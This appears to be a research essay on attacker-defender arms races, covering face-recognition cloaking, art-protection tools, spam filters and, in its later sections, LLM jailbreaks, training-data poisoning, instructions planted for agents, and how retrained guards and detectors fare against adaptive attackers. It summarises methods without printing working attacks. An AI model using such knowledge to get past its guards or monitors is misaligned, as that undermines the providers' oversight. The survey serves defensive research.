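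These results contradict an early defence of Fawkes. Clearview's chief executive had suggested that the company could train on altered photographs. In the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's developers, replied that this would corrupt the model, because the company wouldn't know which of a user's photographs were altered. But the trainer doesn't need to know this, because anyone can download Fawkes, apply it to photographs of other people and train on the original and altered versions.

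The oblivious trainer also did well. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, the one its developers had designed it against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, raised the error rate of a newer recogniser to 100% and also fooled several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month before version 1.0. LowKey fooled MagFace but had much less effect on a recogniser that the team built from CLIP, an OpenAI model for matching images with text. That recogniser misidentified LowKey users 16% of the time.

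Switching to a better tool did not restore the protection that users had lost. Fawkes version 1.0 had fooled one recogniser every time. When half of a person's photographs carried the version 1.0 alteration and half carried the older one, the same recogniser was wrong only 6% of the time, because the photographs with the older, weaker alteration were enough to identify the person.

MagFace and CLIP both appeared within months of the tools, so their success mainly shows that the alterations did not carry over to recognisers that the developers hadn't targeted. The same paper tests the effect of time more directly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs of objects. The team altered images to fool four models of the kind available in 2015. These models had included the right label among their top five guesses 93% of the time, and the alterations cut this to 0%. Another model,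 from December 2015, scored 36% on the altered images. A model from October 2020 scored 86%, compared with 97% on unaltered images. None of the later models had been trained against these alterations.

The CLIP-based recogniser was more robust but slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs than the best alternatives, which might make a company hesitate to adopt it. The team therefore ran MagFace first and used the CLIP-based recogniser only when MagFace found no confident match. This combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on ordinary photographs and kept most of the robustness.

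Some conditions of the experiments may have made the trainer's task easier. FaceScrub is a tidy collection, only one person at a time altered their photographs, and every face was already cropped and aligned. Other conditions favoured the user. The team counted only the recogniser's first guess, while the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. Every online photograph of the user was also altered, which is rarely true in practice, and in one test a single unaltered photograph greatly reduced the protection. For most adults, a trainer could avoid the problem altogether by using only photographs posted before the first tools existed.

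Some evidence suggests that the same contest occurs outside the laboratory. In 2021 Microsoft's recognition service suddenly began to resist Fawkes. Emily Wenger, one of Fawkes's developers, told reporters that the team did not know why, according to NDTV. The developers updated the tool so that it fooled the service again, and Wenger called the contest a cat-and-mouse arms race. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that Microsoft had trained against Fawkes, and reports more than 840,000 downloads of the tool by May 2022. The update could protect only photographs that people altered after installing it, and a trainer can keep using the older ones.

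### Why the order favours the trainer

The trainer's advantage depends first on the photograph staying fixed. Deleting it or posting a better-protected version does not change the copy in the company's gallery.

The trainer's advantage also depends on faces changing slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a recogniser trained on photographs of people aged 20 could still identify them at 30. If faces changed completely every year, old photographs would soon be useless, and the trainer would have to overcome the alterations in each year's new photographs to recognise anyone.

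The trainer's advantage also depends on being free to choose when to train. A trainer who had to build one recogniser today and keep it forever would be as unable to adapt as the user, and LowKey might have protected people against that recogniser indefinitely. In practice, the trainer can wait for a method that works, and it only has to work against alterations that already exist.

Users could take away part of this freedom by keeping their alterations secret. An adaptive trainer learns from the public tool, so the tool might use a secret random key to vary the alterations enough between users that a model resistant to one user's would not resist another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this idea but note that no existing tool achieved it and that designing one was an open problem. Such a tool would also not stop a trainer who waits, because that trainer never studies the tool.

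The order reverses when people disguise themselves from a recogniser that is already running, for example with specially printed glasses. Researchers call this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, which alters the material a model will learn from. The company has already chosen its recogniser, so the wearer has the advantage of being able to experiment with disguises until one works. But Shan and colleagues point out that these disguises usually require full access to the exact model and stop working when the company updates it.

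A disguise also can't be changed once a camera has recorded it. The wearer may go unrecognised today, but a company that keeps the footage can search it again with next year's recogniser. That search would be too late to stop someone who only needed to get through one door, but it could identify someone who wanted nobody ever to know they were there.

*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a tracker can gain from repeated searches, even without a better recogniser. The tracker starts with one photograph of a person and searches a collection that contains altered photographs of that person. It adds each match to its gallery and searches again, usually for four to eight rounds. Each altered photograph it finds reveals something about how the others look. The tracker found more than 80% of the person's photographs in nearly every test against earlier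 methods that alter photographs with generative models.

The same team then made the alterations more varied, so that finding one photograph helped less in finding the next. This cut the tracker's success to around 30% on three of four collections and to about half on the fourth, which had higher-resolution images. Fan and colleagues accept that the user is always at a disadvantage because published photographs cannot change, but they deny that the disadvantage is "fundamental" and regard it as a hard problem that better methods might solve. Their results show that users can make the last mover's task harder. However, their tracker kept the same feature extractor throughout, and they leave the last mover's strongest move, retraining the extractor, to future work.

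Newer tools have the same gap. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, create one reusable mask for all of a person's photographs. In their identification tests, existing recognisers with no training on the masks failed to identify between 81% and 88% of the masked photographs on average, depending on the collection and on the model used to design the mask. A single mask is convenient, but if Fan and colleagues are right about variety, it may also give a tracker a pattern to learn. According to *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), earlier research found that compressing or resizing photographs, which even an unsophisticated trainer can do, removes much of the protection from tools meant to disrupt training.

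### Tools that protect art

Artists face a similar problem with image generators. Someone can train a generator on a few of an artist's pictures and produce new ones in the same style. The artist can alter the pictures before posting them, which makes the artist the attacker and the person training the generator the defender. Glaze, a free tool released in March 2023, makes small changes intended to prevent this imitation. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that the tool may not be future-proof and that people can imitate some artists from older, unprotected work.

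In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They trained generators on protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures and asked people which results were better. People would choose the imitation made from protected art 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. After ordinary image processing, they typically chose it more than 40% of the time for all three tools. Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred the imitation made from protected art 30% of the time when the training program differed slightly from the one Glaze's developers had used.

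The image processing relied on techniques older than the protections, so an imitator would not have had to wait. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets the techniques in the study. Hönig and colleagues object that this leaves every previously protected picture exposed and that someone could adapt to the new version too. On the Glaze website, the developers concede that the tool will probably not be perfect but consider it worth the effort. A new version still helps protect new work. This matters more to artists than to people hiding their faces, because an artist's style may change and an artist at the start of a career has little old work for others to copy.

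*Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool with a different aim, which is to make it risky for companies to scrape art without permission. It alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns wrong associations. Detecting the altered pictures does not necessarily defeat the tool, because a company that then leaves them out of its training data has done what the artist wanted.

That argument fails if the company can clean the pictures and use them anyway. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this. According to the University of Cambridge, the method first identifies altered pictures, then learns what the alterations look like from examples made with the public tools, and finally removes them. It detected 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade without wrongly flagging any others. Like the adaptive trainer of face recognisers, LightShed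 needs access to the tool that artists use.

Companies may no longer need special methods to remove these protections. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* that general-purpose image editing models could remove or weaken six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes. More advanced models generally did better, so a company can improve its results by waiting for newer models. LightShed did poorly in their tests of Mist, another tool for artists. People judged pictures based on unprotected images to be better than LightShed's in over 85% of comparisons. Pictures made with the help of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did far better.

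The team also tried to design protection that would withstand removal, by including one of the editing models in the process that created the alterations. For a defence against face manipulation, the protection survived removal by the same model on only 17% of images, although the sample was just 17 images. A second defence, designed the same way, failed completely. Pleimling and colleagues observe that the owner has only one chance to protect an image. Alterations that survived this model would still have to survive its successors.

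### Which attacks on language models involve commitment

Some attacks on language models resemble altered photographs in that the attacker has to leave behind something the defender can examine later with better methods. But moving last helps the defender less if the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Poisoned training text is the closest match. An attacker publishes text hoping that a developer will train on it and produce a model that, for example, gives bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears. Once the developer has copied the text, the attacker cannot change that copy. The developer can check the collection with a new detector before each training run and drop a suspicious source years after collecting it.

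A language model's developer has a smaller advantage than a facial recognition developer, partly because it can't rely on old data so easily. A recogniser can use photographs from before the first tools existed, because faces change slowly, but a language model trained only on old text would know nothing about recent events. Fawkes and LowKey also had to be public for people to use them, whereas the method used to attack a language model may be secret, so the developer may have no examples to learn from.

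The poisoner also has an easier goal than a person hiding from facial recognition, who has to fool every later recogniser. Corrupting one model for a few months may be enough for the poisoner. If the developer discovers the poison after training, removing the text from the training data does not remove its effect on the weights. The developer has to repair or replace the model, and if it has released the weights, it cannot change the copies that others have already downloaded.

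Attackers also plant instructions in web pages for AI agents to read, which commits them only partly. An attacker who plants an instruction in January and leaves it unchanged faces whatever detector the agent uses in June, which may be much better. But an attacker who controls the page can rewrite it at any time and can test new versions against the agent first. The agent may also act as soon as it reads the page. If it has sent a private file to a stranger, a later detector can be used to explain what happened but not to get the file back. A stored copy of the page is still useful for training, since the attacker cannot alter it to mislead the developer.

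Users also can't change their old conversations with a language model. Suppose that in March someone uses a jailbreak that the provider's guard doesn't recognise. If the provider keeps the conversation, it can run a better detector over it in June, close the account and look for other people who used the same technique. This may deter people who would mind being identified later, but it does little about someone who used a false name and needed only one answer.

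Searching old conversations also produces many false alarms. Suppose a provider rescans 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 contain a successful jailbreak. A detector that finds 90% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations would flag 900 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would contain a jailbreak, so the provider would need a second check before acting on them. As with photographs, whoever keeps the records has the advantage, whether they use it for good or bad purposes. A provider could use the same method to search for political opinions that its users expressed years earlier, and users can limit this only if the provider deletes the conversations.

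An ordinary jailbreak involves no such commitment. The attacker gets the answer within seconds, and the provider cannot take it back, whatever it learns later. The provider can repair the guard before the next attempt, but the attacker can then use a different method.

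## Spam filtering: what constant retraining achieved

Email provides the longest record of defenders retraining against attackers who adapt. The provider, as defender, can update its spam filter, and the spammer, as attacker, can reword the next message, so neither is committed to one strategy for long. Users now see little spam, which suggests that retraining worked, but nearly half of all email sent is still spam.

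### Innocent words

Early statistical filters judged a message by its words. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight:

weight = log (frequency in spam / frequency in legitimate mail)

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the weights are base-10 logarithms and the threshold is 2. If a message contains three words that are each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, its score is 3 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds two words that are each ten times as common in legitimate mail, the score falls to 1 and the message gets through.

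Spammers soon began adding words that the filter associated with legitimate email. They also misspelled words like "Viagra" or broke them up with punctuation so that the filter no longer recognised them.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game. In their model, the spammer knows the filter's weights and loses some utility with each change to a message. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of getting the message through.

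For each incoming message, the filter then calculates which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly that message, and adds up how likely those originals were. A high total counts as evidence of spam. This works because the spammer stops making changes once the score is low enough, so a disguised message usually scores just below the spam threshold, and undoing any one change would push it back above.

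The team tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add or replace up to 20 words per message.

| Spammer's disguise | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words to the messages, all the spam got past the ordinary filter. The other filter missed about as few spam messages as if the spammer had done nothing, and it blocked no legitimate mail in that test. It recovered less of the lost detection when the spammer used synonyms.

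When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep taking turns, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers overused an innocent word, the retrained filter stopped counting it as innocent. Spammers then dropped the word, so it looked innocent again in the next round. Each new model in this experiment learned only from the latest round's mail, so it retained nothing from earlier rounds.

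Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, thought it unrealistic to assume that spammers know everything about the filter, so they measured how easily a spammer could find innocent words without that knowledge. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them to separate the two kinds of mail as accurately as possible.

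A spammer with no access to the filter could add words that are common in published English but rare in spam. A spammer with an account on the service could also send test messages to see which words got spam through. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing word frequencies | 112 words | 149 words |
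| Quick testing | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Thorough testing | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than the naive Bayes filter, but a spammer who could test messages against it could fool it far more easily. Random dictionary words no longer helped against either filter, because spammers had already used so many of them that adding more made a message look more like spam.

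Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. They used word lists to disguise the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, retrained two filters on it and tested them on another 5,000. Before retraining, the disguises cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the other filter. After retraining, both filters blocked practically as much spam as before the attack. However, the test spam used the same word lists as the retraining spam, so the experiment shows that retraining works against a known attack. Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that providers would retrain faster than spammers found new lists.

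Retraining can also make a filter block legitimate mail, because a filter that learns from spam padded with ordinary words may start to count those words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which such padding made a filter block more legitimate messages.

### Images, senders and users' reports

Spammers put text inside images, where filters that read only words could not judge it. Providers added software that reads text in images, and spammers responded by distorting the images. The same distortions are common in phishing, which imitates a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) note that phishers have used these distortions for decades and can still fool detectors with them.

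Filters also began to check where a message came from, using shared lists of servers known to send spam. Rewording the message does not help a sender whose server is on such a list, but using someone else's server does. Spammers moved from sending mail directly to routing it through other people's poorly secured servers and networks of hijacked computers, as Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues recount in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). In *Spam and phishing in 2025*, the security company Kaspersky describes a similar trick by attackers who sent malicious attachments through the mail servers of a reputable cloud provider.

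Developers at first dealt with misspellings one by one. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had a rule that looked for four misspellings of "Viagra". Google (2023) described a more general fix called RETVec, which turns text into numbers for a classifier. Google trained it on artificially altered text so that small changes to a word would matter less. It can help against misspellings that no spammer has used yet, invisible characters, and lookalike letters.

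Installing RETVec in Gmail's spam classifier raised the detection rate by 38% and lowered the false positive rate by 19.4%. Google could not have improved both rates by only moving the classifier's threshold. The 38% presumably applies to one classifier, because Gmail as a whole already blocked nearly all spam.

Providers get many of their training examples from users who report spam. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* described a new language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. The model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. User reports contain errors, since people may mislabel a message by accident or on purpose, or disagree about what counts as spam.

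### Old filters against new spam

Calais Guerra and colleagues measured how long filter updates stay useful. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. A release contains several hundred rules. Each rule checks for one trick and adds points to a message's score if it finds it, and the filter blocks messages that score too high. They switched off rules that depended on outside information, such as lists of servers.

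The rules introduced in each release generally worked best around its release date and matched less spam afterwards. The 2007 release was the best of the six releases for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007. Some tricks nearly vanished once a release detected them, such as subject lines in all capitals, which fell from 13% of spam to 1%. Other tricks spread anyway, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

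Spammers' reactions to the filter probably explain part of the decline. But developers tend to write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak may become rarer even if nobody detects it.

The team also grouped the messages by which releases recognised them as spam.

| Share of all the spam | How the six releases did |
|---|---|
| 41% | Every release caught more than half |
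| 36% | The 2007 and 2009 releases caught about 99% or more, and the three oldest at most 7% |
| 12% | The 2009 release caught nearly all, and earlier ones at most 20% |
| 11% | No release caught more than a third |

Most of the spam that every release struggled with dates from before 2002. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that an even older release had nearly wiped it out, after which developers stopped covering it. Releases removed rules as well as adding them, and the 2003 release dropped 347 of the 2002 release's 655 rules. The kind of spam that the 2007 release detected best became more common again in 2010, perhaps because the newest release was worse at detecting it. The team suggests running old and new filters together to keep retired attacks from coming back.

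Old and new kinds of spam circulate at the same time, partly because some spammers keep using old software. Spammers therefore adapt at different speeds, and a filter update that comes too late to stop the fastest still stops spam from the rest.

### How far the providers have won

Kaspersky found that 44.99% of all email in 2025 was spam. Google reports in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and that it blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If 0.1% of spam gets through, about 10,000 messages reach inboxes each minute, or 14 million a day. Across billions of inboxes, that is less than one message per hundred inboxes a day. The true number may be higher, because a provider cannot easily count spam that neither its filter nor its users recognise.

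Independent tests give similar figures for the best filters. In the June 2026 round of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), a filter from Bitdefender caught 99.982% of spam and 99.940% of phishing without blocking any legitimate mail. Other filters are less dependable. One from Coro caught 99.758% of spam in the December 2025 test but only 92.759% in the March 2026 test, so the share it missed rose thirtyfold in three months. In December it wrongly blocked 0.38% of legitimate mail. At that rate, someone who receives 30 legitimate messages a day would lose one about every nine days.

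Spammers using language models have not defeated the best filters so far. The email security company Barracuda estimates in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that language models write about half of spam. It says spammers appear to use the models to test which wordings get past filters. The estimate is based on messages Barracuda had detected, so it can't be used to work out how much of this spam gets through. But Bitdefender's filter caught more than 99.97% of spam in all three of the Virus Bulletin tests, which took place when such spam was already common.

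Targeted phishing is harder to filter because the attacker can write a plausible message for one recipient. Kaspersky describes emails that asked hospital staff to arrange a patient's transfer and carried malware disguised as medical files. Language models make this kind of personal detail easy to produce. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), researchers collected information about 7,700 participants from the web and automatically wrote an email for each. Participants clicked on these emails almost three times as often as on generic phishing. The click rate measures how persuasive the emails were, but not how many an ordinary filter would have stopped.

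A very strict filter can make this problem worse. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues point out in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) that if a filter accepts only messages that closely resemble legitimate ones, an attacker who gets through must have learned to imitate legitimate mail well. The provider then has trouble noticing the attack and has little to retrain on. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding from attackers which features matter most. A filter that hides them may be easier to evade, but attackers who evade it are more likely to leave traces that the provider can use to repair it.

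Providers have often won in the weakest sense, that a particular attack stops working, although some old tricks come back. They have also made it more expensive to reach people. If a filter blocks 99.9% of spam, a spammer has to send about a thousand messages to deliver one, but sending is so cheap that many spammers evidently still find it worthwhile. The total harm from bulk spam stays within what most users tolerate. A single targeted phishing message can do serious harm, however, so a high blocking rate does not guarantee that the total harm from phishing stays low. After more than twenty years, providers still have not won in the strictest sense, that no attack is left.

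### Most attackers use simple methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most real attackers use much cruder methods than researchers do. Many research attacks use a model's own mathematics to calculate which small change to an input will fool it. To see whether phishers do this, the team looked at pages from the 9,174 that a security company's phishing detector marked as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about half of the 9,174 and stopped when they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion.

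Most of these pages used tricks that require no calculation, such as a blurred logo, a cropped image or a missing company name. The researchers could not rule out that some attackers had used more advanced methods. Their sample also contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would exclude any attack that got a page classified as harmless with high confidence.

Skilled people can do much better when they have a reason to. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. One of them, a single person, needed 12 days and 608 queries. Phishers have little reason to spend that long while blurring a logo still works. That lack of incentive helps a provider trying to reduce the total number of successful attacks, but it is less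 reassuring if one skilled and patient attacker could cause a disaster.

### Do the same conditions hold for language models?

Email providers benefit from spammers' need to send huge volumes of messages. A spammer who wants to reach 10,000 inboxes through a filter that blocks 99.9% of spam has to send 10 million messages. The provider can learn from the first of them and protect the people who would have received the rest. Providers of hosted language models also handle enormous numbers of messages, but a successful jailbreak may appear in only a few of them. An attacker who wants one dangerous answer may get it before the provider has anything to learn from. Model providers do have the same advantage as email providers against misuse that needs scale, such as generating spam or running thousands of scam conversations.

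Developers of language models get fewer free labels than developers of spam filters. People who receive spam are its targets and have a reason to report it, but the person who receives a jailbroken answer is usually the attacker. Anyone later harmed with the help of that answer will probably never see the conversation. Developers therefore have to pay for reports, search for jailbreaks themselves or rely on automated detectors, which may miss the same attacks as the guard.

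Hosted models have the full advantage of central filters because one update protects the whole service. But a central filter is also a more valuable target. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Finding a jailbreak for a popular model is likewise worth more effort than finding one for an obscure model.

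One missed spam message does little harm, so providers can let doubtful messages through. When Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a legitimate message as 10 times as bad as missing a spam message, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 undisguised spam messages. When they treated it as 1,000 times as bad, the filter missed 165. The same leniency would suit a language model's guard against rude jokes, but not its guard against weapon instructions, where a single miss could matter more than many wrongly blocked requests.

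Spammers also get less feedback than people who attack language models. A filter may move a message to the spam folder without telling the sender. Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, looks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. A language model, by contrast, answers or refuses within seconds. That kind of feedback cut the number of words needed to get past the maximum entropy filter from 149 to 9. Query limits and account checks like Facebook's slow down attackers who need many attempts, but do little against someone who learned a working jailbreak elsewhere.

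## Whether a repair stops the next variant

Lowd and Meek showed only that a retrained spam filter can stop an attack it has already seen. An attacker whose method stops working will usually try a variant, so the premise that repairs generalise has to be tested on variants the defence hasn't seen. Since 2024, researchers have run such tests on language models and on programs that play Go. Some found that a guard could learn to stop most variants of an attack from a single example, while others broke nearly every defence they tested.

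### Learning from one example

Research on jailbreaks has mostly aimed at a model that resists every attack from the day of its release, yet attackers publicly broke some of the best defences within hours. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and quickly retrain a guard to block the whole class. Their method has four steps:

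1. The provider finds a jailbreak that worked, for example by checking answers after sending them.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes new prompts that use the same method to ask for other harmful things. The team had it make 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak.
3. The provider retrains the guard on the original jailbreak, the generated ones and ordinary harmless requests.
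4. The provider sets the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

Peng and colleagues tried six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each behind a guard called Llama Guard 2. Some hid the request in a code, for example, and others steered a conversation towards it over several turns. For each kind, the team also prepared a variant that was not in the guard's training data, such as one that used a different code.

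After retraining on one example of each kind of attack, the guard cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. If a jailbreak worked 60% of the time before the repair, a 240-fold cut would reduce that to 0.25% and a 15-fold cut to 4%. An attacker who made 25 independent attempts would then have about a 6% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and a 64% chance at the higher one. The 15-fold cut therefore slows a persistent attacker who uses an unseen variant but doesn't stop them.

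The guard still learned more than the surface features of the attacks. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to block, also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than the guard did.

Most of the guard's improvement came from the generated examples. When it learned only from the observed jailbreaks, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both familiar attacks and variants. With 1,000 attempts at generating examples for each kind of jailbreak, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded. The capability of the model that wrote the examples mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and not every step up in capability helped.

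No attacker in this experiment responded to the retrained guard. The variants were the researchers' guesses at what attackers would do next, and Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knows how the guard retrains might design attacks around it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its production safeguards, and shows that attackers can corrupt the examples such a guard learns from.

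Rapid Response also starts only after someone notices an attack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step in *AdaptiveGuard*. They found that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12% to 50% of requests disguised in three ways it had not seen in training. Their guard compares each input with the safe and unsafe inputs in its training data. If the input is far from both, the guard flags it as unfamiliar and updates a small part of its weights. It flagged 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. It reached its best performance against a typical new attack after two updates, though the slowest case took 38 updates.

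The updates barely changed the guard's performance on familiar prompts, where its score stayed within 0.4% throughout. But that score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only about 85%. A guard with that many errors would be hard to use on a service where harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Harmless users also send unfamiliar prompts, so a guard that treats novelty as a sign of attack may block them first.

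### Retraining on ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues tested retraining on attacks in the order they appeared. Their collection holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The weekly retraining that cut misses from 4% to 0.3% needed no human labels after the first month. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and Piet and colleagues trained the next detector as if those labels were correct. They found that this worked as well as having people label every prompt.

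Self-labelling works when attacks change slowly. The current detector can still recognise a slightly altered jailbreak because it resembles the old ones, and the next detector then learns the alteration. But the current detector labels a completely new kind of jailbreak as harmless, and retraining on that label teaches the next detector to let it through.

Self-labelling didn't help when the detector had too little initial training or was retrained too rarely. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, a detector trained on one week of human labels and never retrained caught 95.5% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining on its own labels raised this to 97.3%, but doing so every two months left it at 95.5%. Weekly retraining on human labels raised it to 99.8%. Retraining only on the prompts the detector classified with the least confidence also didn't help, presumably because it mislabels those most often.

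To test new kinds of attack, the team generated jailbreaks with two automated methods not represented in the collection. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught only 14% from one method and 10% from the other.

Piet and colleagues therefore added active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected exploit from the request. It then adds the exploit to ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 79% and 51% of the successful attacks from the two automated methods.

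Active monitoring can't prevent the first harmful answer, since it begins with that answer. It helps by finding attacks the detector missed, so that the next round of retraining includes them with the right label. On the original collection, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would get about 1,000 false alarms. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts, and doubt that it is accurate enough to retrain a detector automatically.

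The way the team built the collection may also make attacks seem to change more slowly than they do. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 exploits on one website. The team sampled these exploits according to their popularity and paired them with different harmful requests, so much of each week's test repeated exploits from earlier weeks. People wrote all the attacks in 2023, before the detector existed, so none could be a response to it.

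### Attackers who study the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested the situation that Piet and colleagues left out, in which attackers try a prompt, see how the system responds and revise the prompt. They used several kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

Three of the 12 defences were models that developers had trained on known attacks, hoping they would also resist new ones. One had let through 2% of attacks in a standard test with fixed prompts, but an adaptive search raised that to 96%. Another failed every time. Nasr and colleagues say the same happened earlier with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks taught the model to resist only that set. Training gave meaningful protection only when it included a search for new attacks on the current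 version of the model, and then only against the kinds of attack in that search.

Separate detectors did little better. Three of the four the team tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time, even though attackers had to get past both the detector and the model behind it. Many of the successful prompts looked like ordinary notes or instructions, so a detector that blocked them would also have blocked many harmless ones.

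These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. They had large amounts of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing power that would take. In the tests of detectors, the automated attack also had access to the detector's confidence score for each prompt.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and let both it and its attackers keep learning. An earlier team had trained an attacker that human amateurs could beat but that won 97% of its games against KataGo. It did so by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe.

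KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. The repaired KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against it, using 8% of the computing used for the defence. The attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. A second attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search.

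The team next ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo.

| Match | Which side trained last | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker against original KataGo | Attacker | 97% |
| Original attacker against KataGo after the developer's repair | KataGo | 0% |
| Retrained attacker against the same KataGo | Attacker | 92% |
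| Earlier attackers against KataGo after nine rounds | KataGo | A few percent |
| Final attacker against KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker | 42–90%, depending on how far KataGo searches |

The table shows why the results on language models don't contradict each other. Peng and colleagues and Piet and colleagues held the attacks fixed, as in the rows where KataGo trained last, while Nasr and colleagues held the defences fixed, as in the other rows. Both kinds of result appeared with KataGo.

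Over nine repairs, KataGo learned to handle each version of the attack it had met, but it never learned the general idea, as a human player would. All the attackers in the nine rounds used ring-shaped groups that differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against each version about equally well. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't help, since a new attacker beat that version in 78% of games. In online learning theory, a defender can reach a point where it stops making mistakes, but KataGo had not reached it after nine rounds.

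The repairs did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the team trained a new attacker without exposing it to the earlier versions of the repaired KataGo. Its training used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games even when KataGo searched far more than that, so extra search protected KataGo from some variants but not all.

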